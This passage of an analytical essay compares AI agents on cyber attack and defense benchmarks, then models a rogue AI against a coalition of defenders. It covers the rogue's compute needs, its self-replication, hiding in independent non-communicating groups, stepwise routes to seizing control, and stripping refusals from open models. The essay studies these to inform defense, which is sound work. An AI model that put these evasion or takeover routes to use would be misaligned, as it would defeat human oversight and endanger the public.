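Only two of the four models clearly gained more on attack than on defense. GPT-5.5 gained more on defense. DeepSeek v4 Pro could not have gained anything on attack because its attack run had a limit of $0.75, below the $0.80 cut-off.

High scores also leave little room for gains. At $0.80, Claude Opus 4.8 was 8.7 points short of a perfect score on defense and 44.4 short on attack. The extra budget added 2.6 points on defense and 18.8 on attack, but as shares of the missing points these gains are much closer, at 30 and 42 percent. GPT-5.5 recovered 27 percent on defense and 31 percent on attack, so its reversal disappears by this measure. Only DeepSeek v4 Flash still shows a large difference, with 0 percent on defense and 43 percent on attack.

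The models may also have memorized some of the answers. The BOTS data has been public since 2017, and when Kassianik and colleagues gave the models only the questions and no tools, GPT-5.5 earned 54.9 percent of the points and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 50.0 percent. A larger budget can't improve an answer that a model has already memorized. Memorization doesn't explain all of the results, because Claude Fable 5 scored 14.6 percent without tools and 88.4 percent with them.

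Doubling DeepSeek's limit provides weaker evidence than it looks. Although the model was allowed to spend more, it made only 11 percent more tool calls, and the run cost $39.29, less than the $43.50 for the run with the lower limit. The interval for the change in score runs from −4.9 to +6.9 points, so the gain could still be as large as GPT-5.5's.

Scores also varied for reasons unrelated to budget. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.4 percent on defense in one run and 78.8 percent in another ten days later, after the status of the testers' account changed. This 12.6-point drop is larger than any defensive gain in the table.

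Finally, the study varied the budget for each task, not the number of copies. Kassianik and colleagues averaged their three runs per task and did not report how often at least one succeeded. Extra copies could widen the gap, because a copy that finds the hidden text in a hacking challenge can usually recognize it, while an investigator with three different answers has to choose among them.

### Searching without a question

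Unlike BOTS, which tells agents what to find out, *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave them between 75,000 and 135,000 log records and had them look for malicious events without any guiding questions. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged an average of 3.8 percent of the malicious events. To pass, a model had to flag half the events for every type of attacker activity, and none did.

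Spending more on a better model brought a modest improvement. According to MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models*, Claude Opus 4.6 found three times as many malicious events as Google's Gemini 3 Flash but cost 100 times as much. Simbian, the company behind the test, sells AI security products, so it has an interest in showing that models alone aren't enough. Stronger models have appeared since.

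The test used a single agent that had to guess which searches to run. A defender with a hundred copies could have each read about a thousand records in full, which would probably catch events that searches would miss. But many steps of an attack look harmless on their own, and a hundred readers would raise more false alarms, so it is unclear how much this would help.

### Contests between attacking and defending agents

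*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) tested eight agents on 40 real flaws that outsiders had reported for a reward. The agents had up to three attempts to find a flaw, exploit a known one or patch it. The best success rates were 12.5 percent for finding, 67.5 percent for exploiting and 90 percent for patching. Three commercial coding agents were much better at patching than exploiting, while the other five were fairly balanced between the two.

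These results are now mainly of historical interest. A patch passed if it stopped one known exploit and the program still passed its tests, a check that later studies of AI repairs found too lenient. The effect of hints is still relevant to running many copies. When Zhang and colleagues told agents which general type of weakness to look for, the total reward value of the flaws they found rose from $9,700 to $18,705. There are fewer than 1,000 such types, so attackers and defenders could both assign a different one to each copy.

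In October 2025, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published *Cybersecurity AI*, in which agents competed directly in 23 matches. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to protect their own while attacking the other team's. Each team ran one attacking and one defending copy of Claude Sonnet 4, for a total of 46 attacks and 46 defenses.

| Result | Number of 46 | Share |
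|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the other machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both, and nobody got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Balassone and colleagues found that defending agents did better than attacking agents, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when they counted only patches that left the services running. Defending agents often broke something by changing settings unrelated to the flaw. Captured flags decided only 3 of the 11 matches that had a winner, and the others depended mostly on whose services stayed up.

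The stricter measures put defenders at a disadvantage because they count a team that patched nothing as a failure even if nobody broke in, and attackers never got into 33 of the 46 machines. Other conditions favored defenders, who had full administrator access while attackers started with only a network address, and 15 minutes is short for an attack with several stages. Twelve matches were draws. Each team had only one attacker and one defender, so the contests don't show how much either side would gain from more copies.

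Defenders can also damage their own systems when they respond to an intruder. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models that could disconnect machines, block web domains and reset accounts while a simulated attack unfolded over 15 steps. The models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but in 45 to 82.5 percent of episodes they also took at least one wrong action. GPT-5.2 acted in every episode, at about the fourth step, and had the highest error rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until about the eleventh step and had the lowest error rate, but it took no action in more than a third of episodes.

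Extra copies could shorten that wait by checking the evidence on several machines at once, but letting each copy act on its own judgment would be riskier. If a thousand copies each have a 1 percent chance of wrongly disconnecting a machine, they will disconnect about ten that were working normally, possibly including one that runs the company's payments.

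## A small rogue AI against a large coalition of defenders

In most of the examples so far, attackers and defenders had the same number of copies. A rogue AI would probably have far fewer than the companies and governments trying to stop it. How much that matters depends partly on the rogue's goal, since staying hidden takes much less than seizing control, and partly on how many of their copies the defenders can use.

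### How many copies each side could run

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, written for Epoch AI, estimated how many agents the world's AI chips could run, counting each continuously running session as one agent. Because a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits AI chip production, they projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027, converted them into a number of chips, and multiplied by the number of agents one chip can run at once.

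Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the chips could run between 33 and 171 million agents using today's most capable models. Because agents work through nights and weekends, they would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

Defenders would get only part of the projected capacity, because most of the chips will be busy with research or paying customers. OpenAI alone serves about a billion users. The coalition would also need members beyond the leading AI developers, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If the coalition could spare 1 percent of the projected capacity, it would have between 330,000 and 1.7 million frontier agents.

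It is harder to estimate how many copies a rogue AI could run. In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, saw no decisive barrier to rogue agents running enough copies to do the work of thousands or even millions of people. Critics doubted that rogues could rival companies with vastly more chips. They also argued that a larger rogue population is easier to detect, and that governments can police chip rentals more easily than the crimes that might pay for them.

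An older Epoch AI estimate gives a rough idea of how many chips a million human-equivalents would need. It assumed that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, for running its models, and that these could match about 7 million workers on tasks GPT-5 could do. At that rate, a million human-equivalents would need about 70,000 chips, or about a third of 1 percent of the 20 million that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* counts worldwide. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 400,000 to 300 million workers, so a million human-equivalents could need anywhere from 1,600 to 1.2 million chips.

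If a chip rents for $2 an hour, 70,000 of them cost about $1.2 billion a year. A thousand human-equivalents would need only 70 chips, at about $1.2 million a year, which many criminal groups could afford. This makes METR's lower figure much easier to believe than its higher one.

Since 2024, AI systems have improved at several of the steps involved. Success on AISI's tests of self-replication rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). The paper itself reports agents that broke into computers and copied themselves from one to the next across several locations. AISI saw no agent try to replicate spontaneously.

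In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described two obstacles. Agents failed on long tasks, and they couldn't reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies require. Long tasks are now less of an obstacle, since GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest network lasted 42.6 hours without human help. Identity checks stop an agent only if it tries to rent from a seller who performs them, not if it breaks into other people's machines.

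Hardware is a harder limit to get around, because the largest models don't fit on one server. A model with five terabytes of weights (the numbers that training produces) would fill the memory of at least eight servers with eight H100s each. Those servers could run many copies at once, but the rogue would need all of them to run even one copy. Someone could also set loose a smaller model that anyone can download, which needs less hardware but is less capable.

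*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional forecast on LessWrong, describes 100,000 rogue instances by November 2026 and a million by April 2027. In the comments, its author thought a model as large as the one in the story would never exceed a few million instances. The real attacks that the FBI described in November 2026 came from people directing AI agents, not from agents acting on their own.

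A million rogue copies would be heavily outnumbered if the coalition used all its capacity, but would face roughly equal numbers if it used only 1 percent. The rogue would also have to keep growing to maintain its share of the world's capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, so a rogue that kept the same chips would see its share fall by almost four-fifths. An agreement to slow AI development could weaken the coalition's advantage from growth, because companies would comply and the rogue would not.

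### How much the numbers matter

Economists describe fights between unequal sides with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's effort into its chance of winning. The best-known form carries the name of Gordon Tullock, who used it to study lobbying, and Stergios Skaperdas later showed which simple assumptions lead to it. Let A be the rogue's copies and D the coalition's. One version is:

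odds of the rogue's success = c × A^a / D^d

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The constant c covers everything except the number of copies, such as the quality of each side's AI models. The exponents a and d measure how much extra copies help each side. Doubling a side's copies doubles its odds if its exponent is 1, multiplies them by 1.41 if it is 0.5, and leaves them unchanged if it is 0.

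If both sides grow k-fold, the rogue's odds change by a factor of k^(a−d). If a is 1 and d is 0.5, doubling both sides raises the rogue's odds by 41 percent. If the rogue alone grows tenfold, the coalition has to grow a hundredfold to restore the old odds. When the exponents are equal, only the ratio of the two sides matters, and when a is smaller than d, equal growth on both sides lowers the rogue's odds.

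The table shows the rogue's chance of success if its odds start at 1 to 100 and both sides grow equally.

| Growth of both sides | a = 1, d = 0.5 | a = d | a = 0.5, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10-fold | 3% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 100-fold | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000-fold | 24% | 1% | 0.03% |

Nobody has measured a or d. The published contests between AI agents used at most a few attackers, so they can't show how the odds change as the number of copies grows. The exponents in the table are invented, and the formula is useful mainly for showing how much the result depends on them.

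Real exponents would also fall toward zero as a side grows. In the earlier race between an attacker and a defender, ten times as many copies cut the attacker's total time to about a quarter at first but barely changed it beyond a thousand copies.

A small rogue AI may still gain a lot from each extra copy, while a large coalition has already shortened its work as far as extra copies can shorten it. A tenfold increase in copies could then help the rogue more, even if both sides did the same kind of work. But this advantage would shrink as the rogue grew, and the coalition could still improve its odds by cutting the waiting times in its rollouts.

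Garfinkel and Dafoe give another reason not to treat the exponents as fixed. They also use contest success functions, and they find that growth favors first offense and then defense in a simple model of ground invasions, as it does in their zero-day model. An army too small to cover its front leaves gaps, and a large enough army closes them. An article in War on the Rocks, a defense and foreign policy publication, also uses armies that double in size to show that numbers can matter without any new weapon. On this view, a exceeds d at first and falls below it later. The difficulty for the coalition is getting through the early stage, when even a ten-to-one advantage doesn't prevent a temporary loss of ground, as the zero-day example showed.

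*Clausewitz on Auctions* (Häfner, 2012) gives a reason to use Tullock's formula in models of war. It treats a war as a tug-of-war made up of many battles, each of which works like an auction where both sides pay their bids and the higher bid wins. Adding up many such battles leads to a formula of Tullock's kind. The formula therefore suits a long conflict with many separate engagements better than a single surprise attack, which one clever idea could decide.

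Copies also differ in ability, which the formula includes in c. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a forum post that its author calls not well argued for, proposes that a defending AI needs broadly all the abilities of the attacking AI. If so, a defender could not make up for a weaker model by running more copies. On AISI's hardest network, where GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, even a thousand copies of Sol probably could not have replaced one copy of Astra. A coalition with better models than the rogue would have this advantage instead, and leading developers usually have stronger models than the ones anyone can download.

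### How the rogue's goal changes the task

| The rogue's goal | What the rogue needs | What the coalition needs |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | One hidden copy | To find every copy |
| Earn money | Any victims who pay | To protect most victims, or stop the payments |
| Cause great damage | One success against a critical target | To protect every such target, or recover quickly |
| Seize control | Many successes in order, without discovery | To notice in time and respond |

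A rogue AI that only wants to survive has the easiest task. Suppose it runs in several hiding places, and the defenders have an independent 99 percent chance of finding each one. They find all of them 90 percent of the time when there are ten, 37 percent when there are 100, and almost never when there are 1,000.

In practice, the hiding places would not be independent, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices, and a clue that exposes one may expose hundreds. If the copies exchange messages, a captured machine may also lead the defenders to others. Making the same choices wastes an attacker's effort when its copies search for flaws, but it is an even bigger weakness for a rogue in hiding. The rogue would be safest if it split into many groups that behave differently and never communicate. Police have rarely managed to eliminate hacker networks organized even partly this way.

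The coalition would also have to worry about copies that aren't running. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made further copies of a stolen model's weights. But a stored file does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable chips. Defenders who can't find every file might still watch most of the places where a large model could run, although the paper also argues that a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on a cluster nobody monitors.

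Keeping a rogue population small is much easier than eliminating it. Suppose 1,000 copies double every month. If the defenders then remove 60 percent of them each month, about 107 remain after ten months. If they remove only 40 percent, there are about 6,200. The population shrinks whenever the defenders remove more than half each month, so the coalition doesn't have to find every copy. A rogue population held at a hundred copies could still commit crimes, but it would have little chance of causing harm on a larger scale. *The Closing Window* notes that some self-replicating systems might spread widely while remaining far from able to cause large-scale harm.

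To seize control, a rogue AI might have to break into several companies, take over enough computing power to matter and disable the people who could shut it down. Suppose this takes ten operations in a row, each with a 20 percent chance of alerting the defenders even if it works. The rogue would have about an 11 percent chance of going unnoticed throughout. More copies could make each operation more likely to work, but they would also create more activity for the defenders to notice.

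The rogue could have a hundred groups each try the whole sequence. If the attempts were independent, at least one would almost certainly succeed. But once the defenders notice one attempt, they know what to look for everywhere else, so the attempts are no longer independent. Groups that never communicate are the best at hiding but the least able to combine their work, so the rogue has to accept a higher risk of detection to attempt anything that needs many groups at once.

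Detecting a rogue AI only helps if someone acts on it. In the CISA tests, one of the two security teams never acted. If a rogue's operations take hours and a government takes days to agree on a response, the rogue might finish before the government responds. The coalition's slowest steps would then be human decisions, which extra copies of an AI can't make.

The remaining goals fall between these. A rogue that wants money resembles an ordinary criminal who will take any victim, and the fictional timeline gives this goal to 70 percent of its rogue AIs. Only 3 percent pursue destructive goals, but most of the story's countermeasures target that group. A rogue that wants to cause damage needs to succeed only once, perhaps against a power grid, so the defenders have to protect every critical target. Backups help more against this than against theft, because they can turn a disaster into an interruption.

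### What the coalition can do with spare copies

A large coalition would soon have more AI copies than it can use for repairs. Once it has enough to write and test patches as fast as reviewers can approve them, the rest can do other work.

The coalition's AI instances could attack its own systems, which Zhuo and colleagues argue defenders should do before attackers can. In their proposal, agents would break into replicas of real systems and record how each attack worked, and defenders would turn those records into patches and tests. Zhuo and colleagues expect such agents to show which flaws attackers are most likely to use. That would help with the repair backlog, because a maintainer with a thousand reports could start with the flaws that complete an attacker's route to something important.

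The coalition could divide test attacks on networks well among many copies. At the speed and cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest network, 100,000 spare copies could attack about 156,000 networks of that size a day, for about $26 million a day. The coalition would need permission from the networks' owners, and someone would have to fix the weaknesses that each successful attack exposed.

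Zhuo and colleagues explain that restrictions on AI models won't stop profit-seeking criminals. Someone who controls a downloadable model can remove its tendency to refuse with a little more training, and filters on a company's servers don't apply to a copy that runs elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to a rogue AI that runs its own copies.

Their paper also raises the main objection to the proposal, which is that hacking agents are dangerous. They suggest three safeguards:

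- Developers would test each version's hacking ability and decide from the result where it may operate.
- The strongest agents would work only in closely audited replicas with no connection to the internet.
- Developers would use the records of those agents' attacks to train separate agents that can only detect and repair flaws, and would release only those.

Against a rogue AI, these safeguards would have to do more than prevent theft, because the coalition's hacking agents might have goals that conflict with their operators', especially if they come from the same model as the rogue. A replica network would have to contain an agent that is very good at breaking out of networks.

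In February, Zhuo and colleagues thought that expert hacking agents would be difficult to train, partly because good records of real attacks are scarce and agents handled security tools poorly. The best Cybench score they listed was 55 percent. Later that year, GPT-5.5 scored 94 percent in a comparison by Kassianik and colleagues. Because of this improvement, the difficulty of building such agents is no longer a strong objection, and building them has become more dangerous.

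Spare copies could also check new code before release, rewrite old, unmaintained components, and formally verify some of their properties. Such general measures matter because, as *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* explains, a defender who rules out a whole category of flaws doesn't need to know how an attacker would have used any of them.

Rewriting a hospital's booking system takes longer than patching it, though, and the hospital still has to switch to the new one, so the work would have to start well before a rogue AI appeared. Invention may not speed up in proportion to the number of copies either. Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that the difficulty of dividing work and recombining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers. The argument concerns AI research, but it would apply equally to a million copies designing a new kind of defense.

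Finally, the coalition could search for the rogue's machines. In the fictional timeline, a cloud company notices several accounts that pay in cryptocurrency for large amounts of computing and run memory-intensive programs. Spare copies could look for such patterns in every cloud company's records at once. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI, so two governments could order searches covering most of it. Based on Epoch AI's world total, the remaining 18 percent would be about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, about twice the 1.7 million that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates for OpenAI in 2025.

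Cloud companies would have to cooperate, and some might have reasons not to. In the story, someone at the cloud company realizes that its customer may be a highly capable AI, copies the weights and sells access to them instead of telling the authorities. Searches would also miss many small rogues. A large model needs hardware that is easy to notice, but *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that each generation of models brings self-replication closer to cheap, common hardware, where containment is much harder. The coalition therefore has a reason to find rogues early, while they still need conspicuous machines.

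### Whether a majority can do whatever a minority can

The expectation that the larger side wins often rests on an idea from AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) states that for any strategy an AI whose goals conflict with people's could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources and power that are useful for many different goals.

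If the assumption holds, a majority is fairly safe. Suppose people and the AI systems that serve them control 99 percent of the world's resources and a rogue AI controls 1 percent. The majority could split into 99 groups of the rogue's size, and each could do what the rogue does. Together they would expect about 99 percent of the influence. They could probably do better by cooperating to shut the rogue down.

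The assumption fits the search for software flaws well. A coalition with 99 times as many copies as the rogue can run every search the rogue can run. Copying the rogue's strategy also helps the coalition, because it can fix the flaws it finds before the rogue does.

Other strategies lose their value when the majority copies them. A rogue that doesn't need food or clean air could start a pandemic or a war. The coalition could do the same, but releasing a second disease wouldn't protect anyone from the first. A rogue could also erase the records of a thousand hospitals. Defenders who found the rogue's machines could erase them in return, but that wouldn't restore the records. Christiano's assumption is about the influence each side ends up with, and a side that needs people to stay alive and healthy has much more to lose from destruction than one that doesn't. The coalition has to counter these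 attacks with different strategies, such as vaccines and backups, which may take more resources than the attacks do.

Secrecy is also a problem for the coalition, because it can copy a strategy only if it knows about it, and a hidden rogue chooses when to reveal itself. If the rogue's attack takes two days and the coalition needs a week to understand what happened, the coalition can't copy the strategy in time. Zhuo and colleagues' proposal partly addresses this, because a defender who attacks its own systems tries the rogue's strategies in advance. But this works only for strategies that the defender's agents can think of, and a rogue with a better model may find others.

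Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI alignment, raised another objection in the comments on Christiano's post. AI systems that carefully follow their users' wishes will follow mistaken ones too. People may not understand a complicated strategy well enough to approve it, whereas a rogue AI doesn't need anyone's approval. Christiano replied that users could give broad instructions, asking an AI to acquire influence in general, keep them in control of it, and choose its own methods. That works only if people are willing to delegate that much, and a security team that insists on approving every change is not, often for good reasons.

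Wei Dai also thought the word "assumption" was misleading, and preferred to treat the idea as a goal that researchers should work to achieve. Christiano had meant it as a premise for particular arguments, but he agreed that the goal deserved a better name. Treating it as a goal matters in practice for a defender coalition, because a majority doesn't automatically have the rogue's options. It can gain more of them by building agents as capable as the rogue, deciding in advance who may authorize a response, and keeping the replicas and records it would need to understand an attack quickly.

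Some objections concern a much longer period than any contest over computers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a talk that strategy-stealing could fail even after researchers had solved technical alignment. Groups that care about happiness or beauty spend resources on things other than growth, so over time they might lose out to "locust-like" groups that pursue growth and power for their own sake. A company faces a small version of this problem when it chooses between serving customers and spending on defense.

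Christiano raised a related problem that applies sooner. He worried about people who hand their resources to an AI with conflicting goals because it seems like a good idea at the time. The assumption counts those resources on the majority's side, but the rogue gets to use them. Cloud companies that rent chips to a rogue, and customers who pay for its work, would also add to its resources. Many other chip owners might stay out of the contest. A coalition that holds 99 percent of the world's computing power but commits 1 percent of its share would have no more copies working than the rogue.
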